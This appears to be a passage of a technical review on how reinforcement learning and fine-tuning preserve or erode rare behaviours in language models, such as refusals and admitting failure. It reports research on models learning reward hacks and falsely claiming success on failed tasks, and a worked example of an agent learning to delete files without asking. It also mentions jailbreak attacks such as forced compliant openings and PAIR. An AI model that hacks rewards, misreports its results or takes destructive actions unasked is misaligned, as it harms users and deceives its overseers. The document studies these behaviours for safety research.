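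Geodesic's other main example gives the two responses unequal rewards. A model can attempt a task honestly, which succeeds 80% of the time, or use a hack that always earns the reward. If the two start out equally likely, the model learns to hack. If hacking starts out much rarer, the model learns honest work first. For example, if the model attempts the task honestly 10% of the time, hacks 1% of the time and otherwise gives responses that earn nothing, the average reward is 0.09. The push towards honest work is then about 0.071, and the push towards hacking is about 0.009.

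With more training the order reverses. Once the model works honestly 99% of the time and hacks 1% of the time, its average reward is 0.802. That is slightly more than honest work earns, so training now makes honest work less likely and hacking more likely. A hack that led to a disaster and earned no reward once in 10,000 runs would still average 0.9999. Under exact gradients this model always reaches the highest reward eventually, so a favourable start only delays the hack. Sampling makes the delay less reliable, because some runs with a favourable start happened to sample the hack early and learned it.

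The same guarantee applies when the rare response is the good one, but the wait may be far longer than any training run. In the one-logit model used earlier, if the safe response has a reward of 1 and the alternative has a reward of 0.8, the safe response's probability takes about 50,000 units of time to rise from 0.01% to 50%. This is five times as long as it would take if the alternative had a reward of 0.

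Geodesic also applies the mathematics to motives that produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. A developer watching the reward during training could not have told its three simulated runs apart, but only the run that started with more of the aligned motive behaved well in a new situation.

These results all come from a model with one task, three options and a separate logit for each option. Geodesic says explicitly that this doesn't prove language models will behave the same way, and leaves open whether parameterising the model differently could trap it permanently at a lower reward.

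### Traits that spread without a reward

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a more general account of behaviours that the reward doesn't target. Let s be the amount of some trait in a response, and ω the factor by which one update multiplies that response's probability. The change in the average level of the trait is the covariance of ω and s. Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how a trait changes from one generation to the next.

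For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the covariance simplifies to

T × (ω̄ − 1),

where T is the share of responses with the trait and ω̄ is the average of ω among them. If 2% of runs include a question to the user and an update multiplies their probabilities by 0.9 on average, the share falls to 1.8%. If no response shows the trait, no reward can make it more common.

Soubki and colleagues first simulated 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany good responses and rarer if they tended to accompany bad ones, even though the reward did not depend on them. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer, rewarding only correctness. Estimates from the formula closely matched the measured change in how often wrong suggestions swayed the model. This match is weaker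 evidence than it seems, because the formula holds by definition once ω is known, and researchers can measure ω only after the update.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has a similar aim. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common so that researchers can compare them. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reasoning about how to get the reward.

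In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking dominant, however improbable it is at the start. A trait that helps in nearly every task can therefore become dominant even if it starts out rare. Checking a backup before deleting a file helps in only a few tasks, so task variety would favour it much less.

It is unclear how far real models follow these predictions. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier result on reward-seeking from Apollo Research and OpenAI, using versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project on one model, so it is weak evidence about training in general.

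### Correct proofs that the model rarely writes

In the toy models, unlikely responses fall behind because they come up less often. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) found in *Rewarding the Unlikely* that these responses are also at a disadvantage when they do come up.

One study used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. During training, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 9,600 theorems. On 200 held-out theorems, the trained model had a much higher success rate than the original when each got up to 16 attempts per theorem, but a lower one when each got several hundred.

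To find out why, He and colleagues took the correct proofs sampled for the first 800 theorems and ranked them by their probability under the original model. Training had usually raised the probability of the most likely correct proofs, but almost never that of the least likely ones.

Success over many attempts depends on those rare proofs. If a model proves a theorem in half of its attempts, raising that share by a fifth, to 60%, makes no visible difference to its chance of finding at least one proof in 512 attempts, which was already almost 100%. For a theorem that the model proves once in 512 attempts on average, the same relative increase raises that chance from 63% to 70%.

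He and colleagues attribute the bias to the optimiser rather than the GRPO loss, though they don't identify the mechanism. The loss gives equal credit for a 20% relative rise in a proof's probability, whatever its initial probability. Such a rise takes less probability away from other responses when the proof is unlikely, so the loss should, if anything, favour unlikely proofs. A small network choosing among 128 actions showed the same pattern, so the cause isn't specific to language models or proofs.

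Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, pays slightly less for correct proofs that the model already finds likely:

reward = R × (1 − β × (G − rank)/G).

R is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, G is the number of attempts in the group, and the likeliest attempt has rank 1. With the paper's settings of β = 0.25 and G = 32, a correct proof earns about 0.76 if it is the likeliest attempt and 1 if it is the least likely. The penalty is mild, but GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. If 31 of 32 attempts are correct, the average is about 0.85, so training lowers the probability of the likeliest attempt even if it is correct.

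The number of updates per batch also varied between training runs. Extra updates help reinforce unlikely proofs because likely proofs reach the clipping limit first, and later updates then reinforce only the proofs that haven't reached it.

| Training | Updates per batch | Theorems solved during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 1 | 7,860 |
| GRPO, stronger penalty for drifting | 2 | 8,008 |
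| GRPO, stronger penalty for drifting | 3 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward, stronger penalty | 1 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, stronger penalty | 2 | 8,065 |

The unlikeliness reward made the model substantially more likely to succeed when given many attempts, but slightly less likely when given one or two. A control run with only the stronger penalty stopped the decline in success over many attempts but hardly improved on the original model. Each extra update adds about 70 seconds to a batch that otherwise takes about 190, and training became unstable with four.

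In a larger run, the full recipe solved 88.8% of the held-out theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the original model and 87.5% for the version DeepSeek itself trained with reinforcement learning. On the standard miniF2F test, it scored 50.6%, compared with 49.2% for the original model and 51.2% for DeepSeek's version.

The unlikeliness reward could work against rare refusals, because it ranks whole responses by probability and short responses tend to have higher probabilities than long ones. The 51-token refusal that begins with "Sorry" at 2% has a probability of about one in 10,000. A compliant answer of 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about two in a hundred trillion. The refusal would therefore rank as the most likely response in the group and earn the least reward for being correct, even though the model refuses only once in fifty attempts.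 To avoid this, a developer would have to rank kinds of behaviour by the combined probability of all their wordings.

### Does a penalty for drifting keep rare responses alive?

Many reinforcement learning systems penalise the model for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ. Researchers disagree about whether this penalty prevents mode collapse, in which training concentrates probability on a few responses.

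GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues took the pessimistic side in the title of their October 2025 paper, *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*, which *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study of the same penalty, cites. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) takes the other side and offers a proof. If p₀(y) is the starting probability of response y and r(y) its reward, the best possible model under the penalty gives y a probability proportional to

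p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Neither factor is ever zero if the starting model gives every response some probability, so no response disappears completely.

That guarantee is weak, since a response with a probability of one in a billion hasn't disappeared either. More usefully, the formula implies that two responses with equal rewards keep their starting odds relative to each other, so a safe response that starts at 1 to 49 against an equally rewarded alternative stays there. This is better than in Geodesic's model, where the gap keeps widening, but it doesn't make the safe response more common. It also fits He and colleagues' control run, in which a stronger penalty preserved rare proofs without making them more likely.

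A difference in reward between two responses multiplies their odds by exp(difference/β). A safe response that starts at odds of 1 to 49 needs an extra reward of β × ln 49 to become as likely as the alternative. That is 0.08 when β is 0.02 and 0.39 when β is 0.1. A weak penalty therefore lets a modest bonus offset a response's low initial probability, but it also magnifies the effect of errors in the reward. Undervaluing a safe response by 0.1 multiplies the odds against it by 148 when β is 0.02 and by 2.7 when β is 0.1.

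*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that received it. This cancels the factor p_i in the update, much as log loss does for a training example, and leads to a model that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Equally rewarded outcomes would become equally common, however rare some were at first. But outcomes with lower rewards would never disappear. In Geodesic's example, a model trained this way would still hack in 56% of runs. Training would also be noisy, because an outcome with a probability of one in 10,000 would get a weight of 10,000 whenever it occurred.

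### Admitting failure

The most direct safety evidence concerns a behaviour that the reward neither encourages nor penalises. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to admit when its attempt had failed. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only correct solutions and applying no penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model.

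Across 20 repeats of the reinforcement learning, the trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The standard deviation of the admission rate was 3.9 times that of the success rate. In 20 runs with OLMo-2-1B, it was 7.5 times as large. The pattern also appeared in a shortest-path task. In runs with a 7B model, the trained models falsely claimed success in between 2% and 59% of their failures, although success rates also varied more in those runs. Smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models didn't show such a large spread.

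Trivial differences changed the outcome. In one test, Feng and colleagues varied only how the program split each batch for processing, which would make no difference if not for rounding. Admission ranged from 19% to 85% across six ways of splitting the batches. In each of eight other tests, they restored a half-trained model and continued its training ten times with different random samples. In the most extreme of these, final admission ranged from 11% to 88%.

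The rich-get-richer effect doesn't explain this, because Geodesic's result is about the best-rewarded responses, and a failed answer has a negative advantage whether or not the model admits the failure. In the toy model, a negative advantage reverses the feedback. The likelier of two equally bad responses is pushed down more, so the two drift towards equal shares. Average admission fell slightly, from 68% to 63%, but ten runs ended above the starting rate and ten below. Admission was also likely at the start, so low probability can't explain why training neglected it. In the runs where it became rare, though, any later attempt to reinforce it would start from that low rate.

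The results for a harmless phrase were much the same. When the fine-tuning examples included "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to use it, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0% to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end. The reward did not depend on the phrase in either case, so a clear rule in the earlier fine-tuning was evidently enough to keep its use stable. This is encouraging for safety behaviours with an obvious trigger. The trigger for admitting failure is less obvious, because the model must first detect that it has failed.

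Feng and colleagues reduced the variation with a method they call anchoring, which adds a KL penalty only on failed answers in the correct format. On Countdown with the 1.5B model, the standard deviation of admission fell from 18.9 to 8.9 percentage points. Some of that drop came from slower learning. But unanchored models with the same average skill had a standard deviation of 13.9 points, so anchoring seems to do more than slow learning, though this comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects.

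The effect on task skill varied. Anchoring lowered the 1.5B model's success rate on both tasks, by about 8 percentage points on shortest paths. Across 19 pairs of runs with the 7B model, it reduced the standard deviation of the admission rate from 28 to 9 points and raised the success rate by about 7 points. False claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures. Anchoring only the words around the admission had no detectable effect, but anchoring the reasoning before it worked nearly as well as anchoring the whole answer. The model has to change that same reasoning to improve at the task, which may explain why stabilising admission sometimes lowered the success rate.

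Anchoring keeps a model near its starting behaviour, so it helps only if the model already admits its failures. Developers can instead reward admissions directly if they know what to look for and can score it reliably. In Feng and colleagues' coding experiments, such a reward restored reporting in models that still reported some failures, but not in models whose sampled responses no longer included any reports.

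## Are refusals unlikely responses, and does favouring likely ones weaken or protect them?

A refusal can be one of a model's most likely responses or one of its least likely, depending on the model's earlier training and the wording. Training that favours likely responses tends to preserve the refusals a model already gives and slow its learning of new ones. Recent methods that train a model on its own safe responses have worked well, but mostly on models that could already refuse when a prompt encouraged them to.

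### How likely is a refusal?

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, a 2026 paper on code-writing models, estimated how likely five models were to open with one of 22 refusal phrases. The probability was between 52% and 92% in the safety-trained models, and between 3% and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it fell from 86% to 5%. If a single token decided whether that model refused, DFT would keep 86% of the refusal's training signal before the harmful fine-tuning and 5% after it.

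How unlikely a refusal is also depends on its wording. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that stock refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot help with that" are outliers, meaning that a model without safety training assigns them much lower probability than ordinary answers and that their text hardly changes with the request. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began half of its responses to 1,000 harmful instructions with "I cannot provide information". For harmless instructions, the most common opening appeared in only about 1% of responses.

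Zhang and colleagues compared four kinds of target response to the same four harmful prompts, using Llama-3-8B. They measured the gradient only in the model's last layer, which produces the logits, and did not update the model between measurements. The table adds a typical token probability, exp(−loss), assuming each loss is an average per token.

| Target response | Log loss | Typical token probability | Gradient norm |
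|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 0.001 | 58.56 |
| Arbitrary fixed string | 7.09 | 0.0008 | 54.37 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 0.014 | 26.22 |
| Natural safe response to each prompt | 1.23 | 0.29 | 7.34 |

Under log loss, the fixed refusal's gradient is eight times as large as the natural response's. Under DFT, the natural response's gradient would probably be larger. If every token had its response's typical probability, DFT would keep about 0.1% of the fixed refusal's gradient and 29% of the natural response's, which would make the natural response's gradient about 30 times as large. This is an inference from the averages, since Zhang and colleagues did not test DFT.

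The averages also don't show which tokens are unlikely. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities in refusals to 256 harmful instructions, using Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B before safety training. The first few tokens were improbable, but the probability then rose sharply and levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu, Cai and colleagues also prove that when the later tokens are nearly certain, they contribute little gradient in either SFT or DPO, so training mostly changes the opening.

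Suppose the fixed refusal has ten tokens and the last five each have a probability of 0.5. If the average loss is 6.74, the first five must have a typical probability of about three in a million. DFT would then give almost no weight to the tokens that start the refusal.

The natural response's low average loss doesn't show that the model was already inclined to respond safely. Zhang and colleagues' natural responses for this model averaged 117 words, or perhaps 150 tokens. At a loss of 1.23 per token, the total is about 185, compared with 67 for a ten-token fixed refusal, so the natural response is likelier per token but far less likely as a whole. Its low average may also come largely from fluent explanation that follows an improbable first sentence.

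### Do likelier refusals last longer?

An improbable refusal is easy to teach with log loss. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models learned to reproduce a fixed refusal almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even on harmful prompts they had not trained on. They learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as fast. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) shows the risk of such fast learning. When five models trained only on refusals, the rate at which they refused harmful prompts levelled off within a few steps. But by step 10, three of them were also refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts, and by step 30 the other two were as well.

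To make refusals last, Zhang and colleagues propose Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), which replaces stock refusals with responses that explain the harm and redirect the user. An instruction-tuned model writes these responses after being prompted to analyse why the request is harmful. Because such models tend to give stock refusals, the researchers first weaken this tendency by applying a short round of harmful fine-tuning and removing a refusal-related component from the model's internal activations. For Llama-3-8B, this cut the share of training responses that opened with a conventional refusal from 93.9% to 0.2%.

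Three models were trained on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions, then on another 10,000 harmless ones. The table gives the share of harmful responses on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, before and after the second stage.

| Model | Fixed refusals | Instruction-tuned model's usual responses | NEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
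| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

NEST had the lowest harmful rate at both stages on all three models, but every model still gave harmful responses to most requests by the end. NEST also didn't always slow the rise in harmful responses. On Qwen2.5-7B its harmful rate rose by 30 percentage points, compared with 26 for fixed refusals. On Mistral-7B the increases were 60 and 63 points. The difference was large only on Llama-3-8B, at 26 and 38 points, so much of NEST's advantage came from starting with a lower harmful rate.

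NEST's advantage was clearer when Zhang and colleagues continued training Llama-3-8B on mathematics problems. The refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% in the version first trained on fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% in the version first trained with NEST. The advantage didn't come from refusing indiscriminately, since before the mathematics training the two versions refused similar shares of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones (9.6% with NEST and 9.2% with fixed refusals).

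Zhang and colleagues separated probability from some of these other differences in a test on Alpaca-7B. They sampled 50 responses to each prompt and kept those that passed a safety check. They then tried using the most probable of these, the least probable, or a random one as the preferred response for DPO.

| Preferred response | Harmful rate after DPO | After further harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
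| Most probable safe response | 14.8% | 58.6% |
| Random safe response | 11.9% | 61.0% |
| Least probable safe response | 12.9% | 65.8% |

Safety lasted better when the target responses were more likely, but the difference between the most and least likely targets was only 7 points. Zhang and colleagues say the test doesn't separate probability from length, variety or relevance to the prompt. The correlation between a response's improbability and later loss of safety was only 0.28 across all their SFT experiments, but 0.49 to 0.67 within each combination of model and dataset.

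Models with very low failure rates still became unsafe after further training on harmless examples. After standard DPO, an instruction-tuned Mistral model gave harmful responses to 0.1% of requests, but further training on 10,000 harmless examples raised this to 75.4%. With NEST, the rate rose from 0.2% to 71.3%.

NEST's version for DPO has the same gap as rejection sampling. It skips a prompt if none of the 50 samples is safe, which happened for 34% of prompts with Alpaca-7B and about 11.5% with each of two other models. It therefore doesn't train the model on the prompts where a safe response is least likely. Zhang and colleagues suggest drawing more samples or using verified responses from another source.

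Low probability may not be the main reason refusals are fragile. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that harmless fine-tuning disrupts an internal mechanism that routes harmful requests towards refusal. If so, rewording the refusals might help only a little, which would fit the high rates of harmful responses that remained after NEST.

### When preference training lowers refusals

Preference training can make refusals less likely even when its only purpose is to encourage them. DPO raises the preferred response's probability only relative to the rejected one's, so both can fall as long as the rejected one's falls faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. This is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good responses, but it can also go to responses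 with the opposite meaning.

In one experiment, they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Their theory says that this depends on the vectors the model uses to turn its internal state into logits. A one-dimensional example shows how. Suppose "Yes" has the value 1, "No" has −1 and "Never" has −2, and a word's logit is its value times the model's internal state. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the state in the direction

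−1 − (−2) = 1.

Each unit of movement raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers the logits of "No" by 1 and "Never" by 2. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both.

The same thing can happen with whole refusals. Razin and colleagues took a set of unsafe prompts and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train. They ranked refusals above compliant answers and used a reward model to break ties. Because the models already refused often, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of prompts. DPO lowered Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts.

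In these experiments, DPO lowered the refusal rate when the pairs came from the models' own responses, but not when it used "gold" pairs, which came from a variety of other models and had human labels. Razin and colleagues could also prevent the fall by keeping only the 5% of pairs whose two responses had the least similar internal representations. These pairs tended to contain one refusal and one compliant answer. Adding an SFT loss on the preferred response also prevented the fall, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

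Which alternatives gain probability also depends on how likely they already are. Lowering a rejected response's log probability raises the logits of all other responses in proportion to their current probabilities. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes an earlier result by Ren and Sutherland that these updates dominate DPO and concentrate probability on the most likely token. This helps if that token begins a refusal, but a harmful answer gains the most if the token begins one.

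Later work has reduced displacement without fully explaining when it will occur. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports that adding an SFT loss largely suppressed the decline in preferred responses, but did not test whether the decline would have occurred without that loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) examines the penalty for moving away from the starting model. It proves that a penalty f(t), where t is a response's new probability divided by its old one, can resist displacement only if its lowest point is at t = 1 or above. DPO's standard penalty corresponds to t log t, which is lowest at about t = 0.37, so it fails this condition. SquaredPO, a loss that meets the condition, reduced displacement in experiments, although meeting the condition doesn't guarantee this.

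### Safety training on the model's own text

The strongest evidence that favouring likely responses can protect a model comes from methods that keep safety data close to what the model would write anyway. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes an early version, in which the model rewrites a new task's example responses in its own words before fine-tuning. The model is then trained with ordinary log loss on text to which it already assigns fairly high probability, which reduces forgetting.

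Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, apply this idea to safety data. "Safety tax" is their term for the reasoning ability a model loses in safety training. Their method, DGR, has the model rephrase both the reasoning and the answer in each safety example. It keeps the original if the rewrite runs too long or comments on the instructions instead of following them.

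They fine-tuned the reasoning model s1.1-7B on three safety datasets, with and without rewriting. They measured reasoning by average accuracy on four benchmarks, and safety by the average share of safe responses on three.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, DGR | Safety, original text | Safety, DGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.8% | – | 38.3% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
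| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting therefore preserved much more reasoning, especially with DirectRefusal, which pairs short reasoning with stock refusals. But with that dataset, safety on WildJailbreak fell from 98.8% to 91.2% on the 7B model and from 91.6% to 82.0% on the larger s1.1-32B. The other two datasets showed no such fall on the 7B model. WildJailbreak is the nearest of these tests to a rare context because it disguises harmful requests in unusual framings.

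Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to raise the 7B model's safety score from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%. They conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. However, the models trained on ten examples failed to answer between 48% and 70% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, while the original model answered them all.

One of their results seems to be even stronger evidence for using likely text, but it is hard to trust. When they trained only a small set of added parameters, the safety score stayed at 38.3% with the original DirectRefusal text and rose to 98.7% with the rewritten text. But the model trained on the original text matched the untrained model to one decimal place on five of eight benchmarks. Either the training hardly changed the model or the comparison contains an error.

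DGR changes the text but still trains on a fixed dataset. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, instead train on responses that the model samples as it learns. Their method, OPSA, uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher, whose prompt includes an extra instruction that encourages it to refuse harmful requests or answer harmless ones helpfully. The student, the model being trained, responds without that instruction. At each token of its response, training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's.

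Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with ThinkSafe, which has the model generate safe responses in advance, then trains it on them with log loss. Both methods used prompts from the same dataset. Averaged over five reasoning models, OPSA scored 4.0 points higher than ThinkSafe on combined safety and 3.0 points higher on reasoning. On Qwen3-1.7B, the average harmful rate was 49.2% before training, 13.8% after ThinkSafe and 3.9% after OPSA. But that model refused 11.9% of harmless requests after OPSA, compared with 4.6% after ThinkSafe. On Qwen3-8B, OPSA's harmful rate was slightly higher than ThinkSafe's.

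OPSA helped most when an attacker forced the response to start with a compliant phrase. Against this attack, it beat ThinkSafe on all five models and reduced the attack's success rate to zero on two. Against PAIR, in which another model keeps revising the prompt until an attack works, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy sampling, because OPSA also learns from the teacher's whole prediction at each token and uses an instruction chosen by a search over 30 candidates.

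That search shows how much OPSA depends on what the model can already do. Fu and colleagues measured each instruction's "teacher flip rate", the share of harmful prompts for which it turned an unsafe response into a safe one before any training. They then trained three models with instructions whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In all three, instructions with higher flip rates led to less harmful behaviour after training.

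*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to three problems. The teacher sees a prompt that usually leads to good behaviour, and the student sees a harder version. In the sycophancy training, for instance, only the student's prompt contains a user's wrong answer. The paper compares this method with SFT on teacher responses generated in advance. Before this training, the models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average, compared with 11.2% after SFT and 8.1% after on-policy training.

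For jailbreaks, the teacher was given a plain harmful request and the student was given the same request in disguise. SFT and on-policy training both stopped nearly all of a fixed set of new attacks. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacker against each model. Its success rate against the SFT version was 12% on Qwen3-4B and 4% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1% after on-policy training. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the paper's averages for SFT conflict, with one implying a 13% attack success rate and another giving 5%.

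Their third test comes closer to a rare safety-critical behaviour. The models had to notice a hazard that the user hadn't mentioned, such as the choking risk in a request for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. During training, only the teacher's prompt contained the relevant safety fact. Han and colleagues tested the models on hazards from domains absent from training. On-policy training did better than SFT for two of three models and about as well for the third. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, became worse at answering similar harmless questions.

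On-policy training also damaged other abilities less. After sycophancy training with SFT, gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points on each of three capability tests, but with on-policy training it stayed within about 7 points of its original scores. Han and colleagues did not compare their method with DPO or reinforcement learning.

Other work broadly supports training on a model's own responses. *PolicyAlign* (2026) had models learn from their own behaviour under a written safety policy. This reduced attack success on AdvBench to zero for three models, with less over-refusal than other training methods. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that SFT on safety data can reduce the reasoning ability of reasoning models, and that some safety datasets bring little benefit. It recommends reinforcement learning instead.

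### Why staying close to the starting model helps

To explain these results, Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that a model forgets more the further its predictions on the new task move from the starting model's, as measured by KL divergence. Many models could solve the task, and on-policy reinforcement learning tends to reach one close to the starting model because it only reweights responses that model already gives. SFT can pull the model much further away, towards an arbitrary set of examples.

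This explanation also implies a limit. Suppose a model refuses some request with total probability p. Of all the models that always refuse it, the closest is the one that perfect rejection sampling would produce. Its KL divergence from the starting model on that request is

log(1/p).

That is 0.15 if the model refuses 86% of the time, 3.0 if it refuses 5% of the time and 9.2 if it refuses 0.01% of the time. The less often a model already refuses, the more it has to change to refuse every time, however carefully developers choose the examples.

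Self-generated text may not be essential. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) found that SFT could reproduce the benefits of self-generated data by leaving out the least probable tokens, so the benefits seem to come mainly from training on likely tokens. This directly supports favouring them, but the same filter could remove "Sorry" from a refusal and leave only the text that follows.

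Training that favours likely tokens does not always keep the model close to where it started. In the medical experiment by Wang and colleagues, DFT moved the model further than SFT did.

Nor does on-policy sampling always make a small update for an unlikely token. OPSA and Han and colleagues' method compare the student with the teacher in different ways. Forward KL weights the differences between them by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL weights them by the student's. Suppose the only possible first tokens are "Sorry" and "Sure", and the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 99%. If the student's probability is p, the push on the logit of "Sorry" is

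- 0.99 − p for forward KL
- p(1 − p) × (log(0.99/0.01) − log(p/(1 − p))) for reverse KL.

| Student's probability of "Sorry" | Log loss | DFT | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1.15 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.0014 |

OPSA uses an equal mixture of the two, so training pushes the student strongly towards "Sorry" even if the student almost never produces it. Every response has a first word, and the teacher's prediction for it covers both "Sorry" and "Sure", so the student learns about "Sorry" even when it writes "Sure". OPSA's success is therefore evidence for training on the model's own responses, but not for giving its unlikely tokens less weight.

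This advantage shrinks later in a response. If an agent should stop and ask when it discovers that a folder contains the only copy of a database, the teacher can correct it only in runs where the agent makes that discovery. A decision that depends on an unusual series of earlier steps may get no training signal, even if the teacher would strongly favour asking.

Han and colleagues' method uses reverse KL, so its updates shrink for unlikely responses, though less than DFT's. In their jailbreak experiment, between 32% and 38% of the fixed attacks succeeded against the untrained models. These models already resisted most of the attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method teaches a response that a model almost never gives. Han and colleagues say the method needs a prompt under which the teacher already behaves well.

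### The same inertia in both directions

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from different starting points. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B illustrates this if we treat its refusal openings as a single response in the one-logit model used earlier. When the model refuses 86% of the time, harmful examples need 2.7 units of training to bring refusals down to 50% under log loss and 9.6 under DFT. DFT protects refusals here because compliance is the unlikely response. Once refusals have fallen to 5%, refusal is the unlikely response, so DFT slows the recovery. Safe examples then need 3.9 units to bring refusals back to 50% under log loss and 24.8 under DFT.

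Harmless fine-tuning can erode refusals too. Suppose it pulls the refusal logit down with a constant strength of 0.1, while refusal examples in the same dataset push it up. Under log loss, the two forces balance when

1 − p = 0.1,

so refusals settle at 90%, wherever they started. Under DFT, they balance when

p(1 − p) = 0.1,

which has two solutions, 11% and 89%. A model that refuses more than 11% of the time moves towards 89%. One that starts below 11% loses its refusals altogether, because the push from the refusal examples weakens as they become less likely. If the downward pull is stronger than 0.25, DFT can't sustain refusals from any starting point, whereas log loss would still hold them at 70% against a pull of 0.3.

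This model predicts a tipping point, which would explain why favouring likely responses could look safe in one experiment and harmful in another. In a real network, the pull would vary during training, and learning to refuse in one context would affect others, so there is no reason to expect the threshold to be exactly 11%.

No published study appears to have trained models on the same safety data with log loss and with a probability-weighted loss, then compared their behaviour in rare contexts. Such an experiment would need at least two starting models, one that usually refuses in those contexts and one that rarely does, and would have to measure the probability of the opening tokens before training. If the effect depends on the starting point, the probability-weighted loss should preserve more of the first model's refusals during later fine-tuning than log loss would, provided the downward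 pull on them is weak. It should also teach the second model fewer refusals.

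## Does averaging hide rare disasters, and can training count the worst cases more?

Training that maximises average reward can teach a model to take a risk that usually turns out well, even if the training data include many cases where it ended badly. Objectives that give the worst outcomes more weight have reduced harm in most experiments. However, they often lower performance somewhat, and they can't correct for a failure that never appears in the data.

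This problem doesn't depend on the model's own probabilities, unlike the feedback loop in which reinforcement learning favours whatever the model already samples most. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent asks before deleting anything in half of its runs, so neither choice is unlikely. Deleting at once earns 1 if nobody needs the files and −0.5 if somebody does, which is the case in 10% of runs. Asking first always earns 0.7, because the reward includes a charge for the extra step. Deleting at once then averages

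0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85.

This beats 0.7, so the agent learns to stop asking. More samples would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise.

If −0.5 is far too mild a score for losing the files, the obvious remedy is a larger penalty, but this helps much less under GRPO than under a plain average, where asking scores higher once the bad outcome scores below −2.

### Hazards that the request doesn't reveal

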